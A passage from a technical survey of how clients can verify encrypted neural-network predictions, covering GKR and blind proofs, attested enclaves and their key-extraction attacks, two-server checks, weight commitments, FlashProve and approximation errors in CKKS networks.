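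4. The client adds the values at Y = 0 and Y = 1. They are 7 and 16, which make 23, or 6 again. It picks another random number, say 5, and gets 7 + 40 + 25 = 72, or 4.
5. The client calculates g(3, 5) from the inputs and weights. This gives 12·6 = 72, or 4, so it accepts.

A server that claims 10 instead of 16 has to replace 5 + 6X with a polynomial that passes the first test, such as 2 + 6X, since 2 + 8 = 10. But at X = 3 this polynomial gives 3 instead of 6, so the server has to prove another false value in the next round. In the last step the client calculates the true value. The server goes undetected only if a random number is a point where its false polynomial equals the true one, and the chance of that here is at most 2/17 in each round.

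The method needs only 20 rounds for a sum of a million terms, although it looks pointless for four. When the computation is encrypted, the server sends the coefficients as ciphertexts. It doesn't need to know their values, because the client's random numbers don't depend on them.

In a deeper network, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 might be the outputs of an earlier layer, which the client doesn't know, so it can't calculate the 12 in the last step. Under GKR, the server supplies the 12 and proves it with another sum-check one layer down. This repeats until the claim is about the client's own record. The client also needs the 6, the value of the weight polynomial. Calculating it requires reading every weight, so for a large model the client needs a shortcut, such as a commitment that the server can open at one point.

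Many other proof systems have the server commit to a polynomial that contains all the intermediate values. Even without encryption, these commitments are often the slowest part of a proof, according to ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR*. They would be much slower in a blind proof, because the server would have to encode every encrypted intermediate value. GKR avoids this because the server supplies only a few numbers per layer, such as the 12, and the next sum-check verifies them. Polyhedra's *GKR protocol in Expander* lists relatively large proofs and slow checking as drawbacks of GKR even without encryption.

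### Laminate

Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Laminate*, run GKR under BGV or BFV encryption. Sum-check suits these schemes because it can work on all slots of a ciphertext at once. In the example, the server has to set x to 3 in the inputs. If one ciphertext holds (1, 2), the inputs with x = 0, and another holds (3, 4), those with x = 1, it computes

−2·(1, 2) + 3·(3, 4) = (7, 8).

These are the values of 7 + Y at 0 and 1. The server needs two multiplications by known numbers and one addition, whether each ciphertext has two slots or 32,768. Peshawaria and colleagues report that earlier blind proofs lost this parallelism, while Laminate keeps it for both the computation and the proof.

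The proof also adds only a fixed number of successive multiplications, however many layers the circuit has. Each layer's sum-check starts from values the server has already computed, so its multiplications don't build on those of another layer's sum-check.

In October 2026 the group replaced its earlier estimates with measurements of a complete C++ implementation, using circuits of 2³⁴ gates:

| Variant | Server's work compared with FHE without a check | Proof size |
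|---|---|---|
| Smaller proofs | 21 to 33 times | 52 to 54 MB |
| Faster server | 10 to 14 times | Larger |

In both variants, the client does much less work per request than it would by evaluating the circuit itself. Peshawaria and colleagues consider this saving the main advance over earlier work on general circuits, although Tremblay Thibault and colleagues achieved it for a single matrix product.

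The weighted sums for one token of Llama 3.1 8B involve about eight billion multiplications and as many additions, or roughly 2³⁴ gates. A language model also uses softmax and other functions that are hard to express as exact arithmetic, so the test shows only that Laminate can handle circuits of this size. At 21 to 33 times the original work, the two-second fraud detector would take about a minute, compared with the 25 hours estimated for Groth16. But it would first have to be reimplemented in BGV or BFV, and the ratio might differ for such a small circuit.

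The proof could also take longer to download than to check. A 54-megabyte proof takes more than four seconds to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and the client needs a new proof for every request.

The first version of *Laminate*, from December 2025, allowed forgery because of an error in the step that packs many small proof messages into a few ciphertexts. Peshawaria and colleagues corrected the error in May 2026 and described a concrete attack. The client now also runs a random test of whether the packed messages have the required form. This adds λ ciphertexts to the proof, where λ is the security parameter (often 128). The server's estimated running time didn't change.

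The error remained after an April revision that added security proofs. GKR itself has been studied for many years, but a new system adds new connecting parts, and a mistake in one of them is enough to allow a forgery. The history of VERITAS and of the IND-CCA1 claim by Viand and colleagues is another reason for caution. Companies should wait to rely on such a scheme until other cryptographers have tried to break it.

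### Decrypting before checking

To check a blind proof, the client has to decrypt ciphertexts that the server may have made up. Tremblay Thibault and colleagues therefore classify blind proofs as secure only against passive servers, and proofs about ciphertexts as secure against active ones. This classification concerns privacy, and a blind proof still stops an active server from passing off a wrong prediction.

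The proof may even help an attacker. A client without a proof might overlook a small change in a score, but a client checking a sound proof rejects almost any change. Suppose the toy cipher's key contains only −1, 0 and 1. The server takes an honest proof and adds 64, the scale, to the first number of a mask. If the first number of the key is 0, the message stays the same and the proof passes. Otherwise the message changes by 1 and the client rejects it. With real ciphertexts the attack usually takes more steps, as in the October 2026 attack on CKKS, but the client's acceptance or rejection gives the server an equally clear signal.

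Decrypting the proof first, and the prediction only if the proof passes, doesn't help, because the server can tamper with the proof's own ciphertexts. The privacy definition in *HELIOPOLIS* doesn't cover these attacks, since its attacker never learns whether the client accepted. (As printed, the definition gives the attacker the verification key, which in this scheme is the secret key. That must be a slip, because no scheme could meet it.)

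The client could hide whether the check passed by behaving the same way after a failure as after a success, but only if the server can't see anyone act on the answer. Knabenhans and colleagues give the example of a contact-tracing app, which has to behave differently when it finds a contact. A bank whose check has failed has no score, but it still has to approve, block or delay the payment.

Fresh keys limit the damage further. Suppose the client uses each key for at most 1,000 requests and discards it after the first rejection. If accepted answers reveal nothing, the server learns only which request was rejected first, if any, so there are 1,001 possible outcomes. The server could have guessed the outcome in advance, so the feedback improves its chance of finding the key by a factor of at most 1,001, which is harmless if that chance was negligible. However, a dishonest server can then force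 the client to change keys and upload new evaluation keys at any time.

New keys don't protect against a rejection that depends on the data. The server can compute, under encryption, a number that is 0 unless the transaction comes from a certain merchant, and add it to the proof. If the client rejects, the server learns that the transaction came from that merchant. With medical records, a single rejection could reveal a diagnosis.

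A check before decryption would close both gaps, because an altered ciphertext would fail it regardless of what the key or the record contained. The server could add a proof about its ciphertext operations, but that proof would also have to cover the work of producing the blind proof, so combining the two would take longer than using the ciphertext proof alone. Attested hardware, as in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, would add less work. If the server also supplied a blind proof, someone who broke the hardware could attack the client's key again but couldn't pass off a wrong prediction.

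### What each kind of proof covers

A proof about ciphertexts can pass when the prediction is wrong. When the toy cipher's server multiplied an encrypted 2 by 11, too much noise made the client read 7 instead of 6. The server had carried out every operation correctly, so a proof about those operations would pass, but a blind proof would fail because 7 isn't the right answer. A blind proof therefore also catches badly chosen encryption parameters, whereas the designer has to make sure they are right when using a proof about ciphertexts.

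| | Proof about ciphertext operations | Blind proof |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The server computed this ciphertext from the client's ciphertexts by the agreed operations | This prediction follows from this record |
| Ciphertext maintenance | Part of the proof | Not part of the proof |
| Too much noise | Can pass unnoticed | Makes the check fail |
| When the client checks | Before decryption | After decryption |
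| Extra protection for the key | Yes, if the client checks against its own ciphertexts | None |
| CKKS | Possible, without efficient proofs of bootstrapping so far | Not with current methods |

The two kinds of proof also differ in who can check them. *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) lists public checking as an advantage of proofs about ciphertexts, though checking some of them requires a secret key. Checking a blind proof normally requires the decryption key. Gama and colleagues let the client make a blind proof publicly checkable by adding a second proof that the client decrypted the first one correctly. This takes seconds for several thousand ciphertexts and adds 13 kilobytes. It could help in a dispute over a wrong prediction, but it doesn't protect the decryption key, because the client has already decrypted everything by then.

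The restriction to exact arithmetic matters most for neural networks. Aranha and colleagues exclude CKKS because their checks require exact equality. A company could convert its model to whole numbers and run it under BGV or BFV, with polynomials as activation functions. It would then have to show that the converted model still predicts well, because the proof covers only the converted version.

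## Attested hardware and repeated computation

A client that trusts a chip manufacturer, or trusts that at least one of two servers is honest, can check a result before decrypting it, whichever FHE operations the server used. No proof system so far covers CKKS bootstrapping efficiently, and the client can check a blind proof only after decryption. Proofs are also much slower, because they require turning the computation into equations.

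### Running the computation in an enclave

Attestation shows the client which program a processor started. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how it works on AMD's server processors, which isolate a whole virtual machine from the cloud host's software. As the virtual machine starts, a small security processor on the chip hashes each page of the virtual machine's memory together with the previous hash. The final hash, called the measurement, changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the pages in a different order.

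For an encrypted prediction, the steps could be:

1. The model owner publishes the evaluation program, and the client calculates the measurement it should produce.
2. The server starts the program in isolation. The program creates a signing key and asks the security processor for a report containing the measurement, a hash of the program's public key and a random number from the client.
3. The security processor signs the report with a key that is unique to the chip and its firmware version.
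4. The client checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one. It also confirms that the report includes its random number, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.
5. The client sends its ciphertext. The program computes the encrypted prediction and signs it together with the request.
6. The client checks this second signature and only then decrypts.

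The client can predict the measurement only if compiling the program always gives exactly the same bytes. Even an embedded timestamp would change the measurement. The measurement also covers only what the machine loads at the start. If the program later reads the model's weights from a disk, the server could swap them without changing the measurement, so the program should contain a fingerprint of the promised weights and check the weights it reads against that fingerprint. Attestation can't show that the program is free of bugs or that nobody took it over after it started.

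### What encryption adds

Drucker and Gueron proposed pairing the two technologies in *Achieving trustworthy Homomorphic Encryption by combining it with a Trusted Execution Environment*. *CHEX-MIX*, by Natarajan and Dai, applies the idea to machine learning with a client, a model owner and a cloud host that don't trust one another. Encryption protects the client's record, while the enclave keeps the host from seeing the weights or changing the computation. This lets the model owner use a public cloud instead of running its own servers.

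The enclave in CHEX-MIX never has the client's secret key, so a leak from it exposes the weights but not the client's data.

A stolen attestation key is more serious, because the server can run any program outside the enclave and sign a report that names the promised program. Without FHE, the client would then send readable data to the attacker. FHE prevents the attacker from reading the data directly, but the attacker can still return altered ciphertexts and try to recover the secret key from the client's reactions.

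Viand and colleagues measured the overhead in 2023 by reimplementing CHEX-MIX for Intel's SGX enclaves. Their medium circuit took 1.26 seconds in the enclave, compared with 0.014 seconds unprotected and 634 seconds for a Groth16 proof. A single ciphertext multiplication took 0.154 seconds instead of 0.002. If the fraud detector slowed by the same factor of 90 as the medium circuit, a two-second prediction would take three minutes. Viand and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to memory, which is much slower inside an enclave and which FHE needs a lot of for its ciphertexts and evaluation keys.

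### Current processors and graphics cards

Newer hardware has much more protected memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGX supported 512 megabytes on personal computers and supports up to a terabyte on servers. A terabyte is enough for the 40 GiB of evaluation keys that the largest HEIR examples require. But Intel made this increase possible by simplifying the memory encryption, which now always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. The hardware also no longer detects when someone replaces memory contents with an older copy.

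The protected area can also include graphics processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the client checks one report from an Intel processor and another from the graphics processor, which releases its session keys only once the attestation is valid. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's older H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its links to other H100s, while the newer B100 encrypts both.

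Large encrypted models need several graphics processors (Bel-0 uses eight). On a machine with several Blackwell chips, a customer can confirm that each chip is in its protected mode, but cannot confirm which software manages the links between the chips or how that software routes the data. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) identifies this as a gap in the current attestation.

Hazy Research measured the 1% overhead on an H100 running an unencrypted language model. FHE moves far more data, so its overhead in a modern enclave could be higher.

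### Stealing the signing key

Viand and colleagues argued in 2023 that attacks on enclaves had mostly exposed secrets and rarely undermined attestation. Chuang and colleagues have since extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. They put a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000 for such an attack.

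The attack exploits the repeating ciphertexts. When Intel's software signs a report, it reads entries from a small table, and which entries it reads depends on the secret key. Chuang and colleagues worked out what each entry looks like when encrypted, then recovered the key from a single signature by watching which entries the software read.

The researchers used the stolen key to sign false reports for unprotected programs. They passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a graphics processor in a different computer. They also extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. The key that signs predictions in the six steps above is the same kind of key.

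The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time required at three minutes. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both treat physical attacks as out of scope, and AMD plans no fix. Excluding these attacks makes sense if the attacker is remote, but Asad and colleagues note that the cloud company usually owns and operates the hardware, so the client has to trust it as owner while distrusting it as operator.

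Some services now require evidence that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accept only particular chips. AMD's standard reports include a chip number that services can check against a list of accepted chips, but cloud companies can choose another kind of signing key that omits this number.

A second attack needs no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The processor hashes this secret repeatedly, fewer times for newer firmware. If version 3 gets the result of seven hashes and version 4 the result of six, version 4 can calculate version 3's key by hashing once more, but version 3 can't reverse a hash to get version 4's key. Someone with the original secret can calculate the key for every version, so requiring up-to-date firmware no longer helps.

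Asad and colleagues say that AMD has patched the flaw that gave the attackers access. But the secret is fixed in the chip's hardware, so a patch can't invalidate a copy that has already been stolen. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with this type of isolation, and a client can reject reports from those chips.

### Comparing two servers

A client that doesn't want to depend on a chip can send the same ciphertext to two companies and accept the result only if their answers match. If at least one company is honest, the client won't accept a wrong result. This doubles the total computation, which is far less than the 10 to 33 times that Laminate's proofs require. The second company can return just a hash of its result, but it must not see the first company's answer beforehand, or it could copy that answer.

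Both companies need the model weights, so this approach suits public models better than proprietary ones. Each also needs the client's evaluation key, so at Belfort's key size of 45 GB, the client would have to upload 90 GB.

The comparison works only if honest servers get identical results. This is difficult for unencrypted neural networks, because rounding makes floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010.

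Most FHE operations use whole numbers and a modulus instead. Modulo 17, for example, 9 + 13 + 5 is 10 in any order. CKKS also uses them, even though its answers are approximate. Its errors come from the randomness the client adds during encryption and from rounding by fixed rules, so two servers that start with the same ciphertext and follow the same steps get the same bits. The servers must agree on the exact steps because, for example, adding two products before relinearisation gives a different ciphertext from adding them afterwards, though both are valid.

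There are three main exceptions:

- **Added randomness.** A server may add noise to its result to hide the weights, and two honest servers would add different noise. They can generate it from a shared secret number instead. The client must not learn this number, or it could remove the noise.
- **Floating-point transforms.** Fast TFHE software uses these to multiply polynomials. One server might return 407 and another 408, which both decrypt to 2 in the toy cipher but have different hashes. The servers could switch to an exact transform such as the NTT. Otherwise the client has to decrypt both results to compare them, which gives up the early check.
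- **Encoding the weights.** CKKS software also uses floating-point arithmetic to turn real-numbered weights into polynomials. The model owner can do this once and give both servers the resulting whole numbers.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In refereed delegation, when two servers disagree, the client can find out which one is right by checking a single step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* traces this method to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum and reports that the blockchain systems Arbitrum and Optimism use it.

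Suppose the computation starts with 3 and has eight steps, which alternately double the number and add 5, all modulo 17. The honest server gets

6, 11, 5, 10, 3, 8, 16, 4.

The other server makes a false addition in step 6 and continues correctly from there:

6, 11, 5, 10, 3, 9, 1, 6.

The client first asks both servers for their value after step 4. Both report 10, so the error came later. The client then asks for their values after step 6, which are 8 and 9, and after step 5, which are both 3, so the servers disagree only about step 6. The client calculates 3 + 5 = 8 and accepts the honest server's final answer, 4.

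Each question halves the range, so a computation with a billion steps takes about 30 questions. The intermediate ciphertexts are too large to send each time, so the servers send hashes of them, built as Merkle trees. A Merkle tree lets a server reveal one piece and prove that it was part of the hashed data. For the last question, the client needs only the numbers that go into one step, perhaps a single multiplication, but if that step uses a private weight, the client sees the weight.

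The method suits FHE better than unencrypted models, where two honest servers might round differently and the client would wrongly blame one of them. It also protects the client's secret key if at least one server is honest, because the client decrypts only the correct result.

### Checking a random path through the network

Most of the March 2026 paper is about a faster check that needs only one server. The model owner first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each prediction, the server commits to every activation in the network, and the client follows a random path back from the output:

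1. The client picks an output neuron and asks for its value, the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and the weights between them.
2. It recalculates the neuron's value and rejects the prediction if the two don't match.
3. It picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

The server mainly has to hash its activations and open a few of them, which takes milliseconds. The paper cites a conventional proof system that needs about 15 minutes for a language model with up to 13 billion parameters.

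The method assumes that models with very different answers also have very different activations. This held in tests with the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B. The check detected the substitute model every time the two models behaved very differently. Three ways of faking the activations failed, including one that used gradient descent to search for values that would pass.

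But a forger can do better by changing a single activation. The fraud detector's last hidden layer has 64 neurons. Suppose one of them has a weight of −1 for "legitimate" and 1 for "fraud". The server raises that neuron's activation by 20 and calculates the output correctly from there. The "legitimate" score falls from 16.46 to −3.54 and the "fraud" score rises from −16.78 to 3.22, which reverses the decision. The output neurons pass the check, so the client notices only if the path it checks goes through the altered neuron, a chance of 1 in 64.

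This example suggests that, at least for a single path, the paper's analysis doesn't extend to arbitrary cheating when a model has only two possible answers, although the paper says it does. The paper leaves the problem open for language models. The check could still deter a covert adversary, because a server that forged 100 predictions this way would have a 79% chance of getting caught.

The paper covers only unencrypted models, and the check would be weaker on ciphertexts. It would probably still catch a server that used the wrong weights throughout, because most of the server's multiplications would be wrong. But in the toy cipher, the server changed the answer with one extra addition, and checking a random path would almost certainly miss one false step among billions.

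The client could instead decrypt the activations and check them. It would then have to tolerate small CKKS errors and decrypt before checking anything. It would also see whole layers of activations, because a single ciphertext holds many activations. The method reveals some activations and weights even without encryption, so it doesn't suit a private model unless the server adds a zero-knowledge proof.

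### What collusion does

| Method | A wrong prediction can pass if | A dishonest client can get the weights if |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The cloud host attacks its own hardware or the manufacturer helps it | The host breaks into the enclave and shares them |
| Two servers, with or without refereed delegation | Both servers collude | Either server shares them |
| Majority vote of three servers | Any two servers collude | Any server shares them |
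| Random path | The server learns the path before it commits | It makes enough requests, even without help |

Two colluding servers can also attack the client's secret key. They return the same made-up ciphertext, the client decrypts it because the two answers match, and the servers observe how the client reacts. Refereed delegation doesn't prevent this because there is no dispute for the client to settle.

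Two honest servers can also fail together. A bug in a shared FHE library gives both the same wrong result, and an intruder at a shared cloud host may be able to alter both results. The client can reduce these risks by choosing companies that use different software and hosts. It could also require each server to run in an enclave from a different manufacturer, so that a single stolen attestation key would not be enough for a forgery.

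## What a passed check says about a neural network's prediction

Suppose the fraud detector returns "legitimate" and the result passes its check. Most checks on encrypted computation show only that the server ran the agreed operations. Showing that it used the promised weights also requires the model owner to commit to them beforehand. Whether the promised model would have given the same answer on unencrypted data depends on the network's design, so even an honest server can return a wrong answer that passes.

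### Tying every prediction to one model

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that a dishonest provider can replace an expensive model with a weaker one that costs less to run. A commitment lets the client detect the swap. In the simplest version, the owner hashes the weights together with a long random number and publishes the hash as a fingerprint. The fingerprint is binding because nobody can find other weights that match it. The random number keeps the weights secret. Without it, a competitor could hash a public model and find out whether the owner had copied it.

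The fingerprint connects the client's tests with its later predictions:

1. The owner publishes the fingerprint.
2. The client sends examples whose correct labels it already knows. Each prediction comes with a proof that the server used weights matching the fingerprint.
3. The client counts the errors and decides whether the model is good enough.
4. Every later prediction comes with a proof that refers to the same fingerprint.

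The owner can also test the model. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, distinguish verifiable inference, which covers one prediction, from verifiable testing, in which the owner proves that a committed model reached a stated accuracy on a stated data set. One proof could convince many clients, and the fingerprint would link that proof to the predictions they receive.

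A commitment, which is a published fingerprint of the model's weights, prevents the owner from showing auditors a carefully built model and giving customers one that is biased or cheaper to run. If the owner hasn't committed to the weights, a proof that keeps them private may show only that some set of weights gives this output. The owner must publish the fingerprint before seeing the test examples, or it could train the model on the answers. Homomorphic encryption helps prevent this because the server can't read the test records.

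### A bad model with a valid fingerprint

A commitment doesn't make the model more accurate. If the bank tests 300 transactions and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 tests. This holds only if later transactions resemble the tested ones.

A passed check also provides little evidence about how a model handles rare cases. Suppose the owner of a fraud detector trained it to approve every payment to one merchant, which accounts for one transaction in 100,000. A test with 1,000 random transactions has about a 1% chance of including any of that merchant's payments. Every later proof for those payments would still pass, because the committed model does approve them.

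A provider can also mislead clients about the model's size. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cites work by Gong and colleagues on "hollow" language models, whose committed private weights satisfy all the model's equations without requiring the advertised computation. For example, a provider might advertise 80 layers but choose weights that make 60 of them pass their input through unchanged. A proof that each layer was computed correctly would still pass. Publishing the weights makes this much harder, because anyone can inspect them.

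### FlashProve

The most advanced system of this kind, FlashProve, proves inference on unencrypted prompts. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced it on November 2, 2026. Anthropic built the prototype with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The provider commits to a model and supplies a zero-knowledge SNARK with each reply, so the client can check the reply without seeing the weights.

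The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its many parts, called experts. About 17 billion weights are active for any one token, and the prover's work grows with that smaller number. Razzaq gives the main measurements in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026):

| Item | Measurement |
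|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Hardware for proving | One Nvidia H100 graphics processor, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of memory |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second, nearly four minutes per batch |
| Proving one request | 17 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 18.8 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
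| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |

According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. In a batch, FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally.

The prover works on finished replies, so the client can read a reply minutes before being able to check it. That delay is fine for an auditor but too long for a bank that has to approve a payment at once. FlashProve generated proofs for a version of the model with 4-bit weights, while the speed comparison used an 8-bit version. The two versions can give different replies, so a provider that serves the 8-bit version would have to generate proofs for that one.

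Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes two programs for checking proofs. The slow one, written in Lean, accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast one, written in C++, is for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof.

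This is better evidence than most systems in this field offer, but Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The prover has not been formally verified either, and a faulty prover could leak information about the owner's weights. Forgery is less of a concern, because a sound checker rejects a false proof whatever program produced it.

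Other groups avoid the proving time by auditing. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a small share of requests to catch providers that substitute models, use coarser weights than promised or charge for too many tokens. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass propose a similar commit-and-audit scheme, CommitLLM, for models with public weights. These audits work best against a covert adversary.

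### If the prompt were encrypted

FlashProve's prover uses the prompt and the model's intermediate values, which the server can read. Under homomorphic encryption, the server would have only ciphertexts of them. The commitment could stay the same because the server would still hold the weights unencrypted, but the rest of the proof would have to change.

The server could instead prove that it carried out the ciphertext operations correctly. For a model of this size, it would also have to prove CKKS bootstrapping, and even the verifiable version of CKKS can't yet do that efficiently. The server could also run FlashProve's prover under encryption and return a blind proof, but this requires exact arithmetic, and the client would have to decrypt the proof before checking it.

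Either way, the mixture of experts would no longer reduce the server's computation. Each token determines which of Maverick's 128 experts to use, but the server can't read the token, so it would have to run every expert and multiply the unwanted results by an encrypted zero. It would compute with nearly all 400 billion weights instead of 17 billion, about 24 times as many, and then have to prove that it did all of this correctly. The client could choose the experts and send its choices to the server, but they would reveal something about the prompt.

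### Honest computations that go wrong

Even if the server runs the agreed operations with the promised weights, the encrypted network is only an approximation of the original. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, divide the difference into two parts:

encrypted output = original output + polynomial error + CKKS error.

The CKKS error comes from noise and is usually tiny. The polynomial error comes from replacing activation functions with polynomials, and it stays small only within a fixed range of inputs.

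Take ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. Between −1 and 1, the polynomial

0.1 + 0.5x + 0.4x²

is never off by more than 0.1. At x = 10, however, it gives 45.1 instead of 10. If the next two layers apply the same polynomial to the result, the number grows to about 836 and then 280,000. Real networks use polynomials of much higher degree, which grow far faster. Once the number exceeds what the ciphertext modulus can hold, it wraps round and the client decrypts garbage.

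Designers usually choose the range by running sample data through the network and recording the largest and smallest values. Kern and colleagues tested this method by setting a digit classifier's ranges with MNIST images and then giving it digits from USPS, another standard collection. With no tampering, 5.18% of the USPS images produced values outside the permitted range. The team ran some of these images under encryption, and every one produced an arithmetic error.

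The group also searched for ordinary-looking images that would push the network's internal values out of range. It started from a normal image and made small changes that moved those values towards the edge of their ranges. With slight rotations, shifts and noise, the failure rate for USPS digits rose to 12.3%. For the larger of two CIFAR-10 image classifiers, none of the unaltered test images produced out-of-range values, but 46.7% did after small rotations and added noise. The smaller classifier failed on only 0.1%.

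These results can pass every check on the server, because the server carried out each ciphertext operation correctly. A proof about those operations would pass, an enclave would sign the result, and two honest servers would agree on it. Even a blind proof would pass if the server evaluated a polynomial outside its range, because the server would still have evaluated the agreed polynomial correctly.

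If the client looks at the decrypted scores, it may notice that they are garbage. Asking for a rerun won't help, since the same record will leave the range again. The request also shows the server that the record was unusual.

### Finding a range that holds for every input

Designers often widen the sampled range, for instance by doubling it. Others rotate the model's internal coordinates to avoid very large values, as Park and colleagues did for Llama-2-7B. Kern and colleagues consider both methods helpful but insufficient, because neither guarantees that every input stays within the range.

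Their own method calculates the range of a neuron's values instead of estimating it from sample data. Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Its value then lies between −3 and 4 for any record, although the sample data might only produce values between −1 and 2. A polynomial that fits well from −3 to 4 is therefore safe for this neuron.

The method works through the whole network one layer at a time. In each layer, a program called a neural network verifier calculates a range for each neuron, allowing for errors introduced by the polynomials in earlier layers. The method then fits a separate polynomial to each neuron's range. No permitted input can take a neuron in the resulting network outside its range, and none did in the tests.

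Calculated ranges are wider than sampled ones, because the verifier has to allow for combinations that may never occur. A polynomial that covers a wider range fits less closely, which can reduce accuracy. The larger CIFAR-10 network classified 75.13% of pictures correctly with calculated ranges and 77.28% with sampled ones. The other networks lost almost no accuracy.

### How small errors can change the answer

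*TAO* (2025), a method for checking unencrypted networks, accepts small deviations in each operation because honest machines can round differently. A client that decrypted and checked the layers of a CKKS computation would need a similar tolerance.

*A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that a network's final answer can be far from right even when every layer is nearly right. For any network with ReLU activations, someone can build another network that computes exactly the same function but lets the server steer the answer with errors inside the tolerance.

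A small version of the construction is enough to reverse a close decision. Suppose a fraud detector has eight layers, and the client accepts an error of up to 0.001 in any number in any layer. For one payment the correct scores are 2.03 for "legitimate" and 1.98 for "fraud". Before committing to the model, the owner adds a spare number to each hidden layer:

1. The first layer always sets the spare number to 0.
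2. Each of the next six layers doubles it.
3. The last layer adds it to the "fraud" score.

Twice 0 is 0, so the spare number never affects an honest computation. The altered network gives the same scores as the original for every input and passes every test the original would pass.

To block the payment, the server reports 0.001 instead of 0 after the first layer, which is within the tolerance, and computes everything else exactly. After six doublings the spare number is 0.064, and the "fraud" score rises to 2.044. This is more than 2.03, so the decision changes, even though the client has checked all eight layers and found nothing wrong.

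Zamir's full construction adds two spare numbers for each score, one to raise it and one to lower it, since ReLU would turn a negative spare number into 0. The last layer multiplies the difference between the two by

M = 2R / (δ·gᵏ⁻²),

where R is the largest possible score, δ the tolerance, g the factor by which each hidden layer enlarges the spare numbers, and k the number of layers. The server can then produce any scores it likes between −R and R.

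The weights needn't look suspicious. For a 20-layer network with scores up to 20, a tolerance of 0.001 and doubling in each layer, M is about 0.15. An error of 0.001 grows to 262 in the hidden layers, and the last layer turns it into a shift of 40, enough to move a score from one end of its range to the other.

A commitment doesn't prevent this attack, because the owner can build the spare numbers into the network before publishing the fingerprint. A test could in principle find the rule that favoured one merchant, because that rule changes some predictions. The spare numbers are harder to find by testing because they don't change any predictions until the server cheats. Ordinary networks may be far more stable than this one, but a client that can't see the weights doesn't know which kind it is using.

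The attack fails if the checks are exact. With a tolerance of zero, each layer has only one acceptable output, so if every layer is correct, the final result is too. Proofs about CKKS ciphertext operations are exact in this sense. Zamir also says that a carefully analysed approximate proof can be sound. Bitan and colleagues designed an approximate version of sum-check, and their analysis tracks how errors in different rounds affect one another.

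Exact checks don't make the encrypted answer accurate, because CKKS itself adds noise. In Zamir's 20-layer example, the network multiplies an early error in a spare number by 40,000. Noise of 0.00001 would grow to 0.4, which could reverse a close decision even if no one tampered with the computation.

### An error bound for the whole network

To trust a close decision, the client needs a limit ε on the total error in each score. In the worst case, the higher score is too high by ε and the lower one is too low by ε, so the decision is certain only if the decrypted scores differ by more than 2ε.

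A client might decrypt a score of 2.03 for "legitimate" and 1.98 for "fraud". With an ε of 0.01, the true score for "legitimate" is at least 2.02 and the true score for "fraud" is at most 1.99, so "legitimate" is right. With an ε of 0.03, the true scores could be 2.00 and 2.01, which would mean "fraud". The client then can't tell which class the original model would have chosen, even though the check has passed.

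Kern and colleagues calculated limits on the polynomial error that hold for every permitted input. They compared networks that use ReLU with networks that use GELU, a smoother activation function that polynomials can approximate more closely. The gaps in the last column come from the 2ε rule and exclude CKKS noise.

| Network | Scores in the sample (GELU) | Error limit, ReLU | Error limit, GELU | Gap needed, GELU |
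|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, two layers | −4.5 to 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.0000038 | 0.0000075 |
| Digits, four layers | −18.9 to 25.0 | 2.93 | 0.00031 | 0.0006 |
| Digits, six layers | −40.3 to 16.7 | 9.34 | 0.046 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller | −13.9 to 17.2 | 49.08 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | −14.7 to 20.3 | 111.40 | 18.64 | 37.3 |

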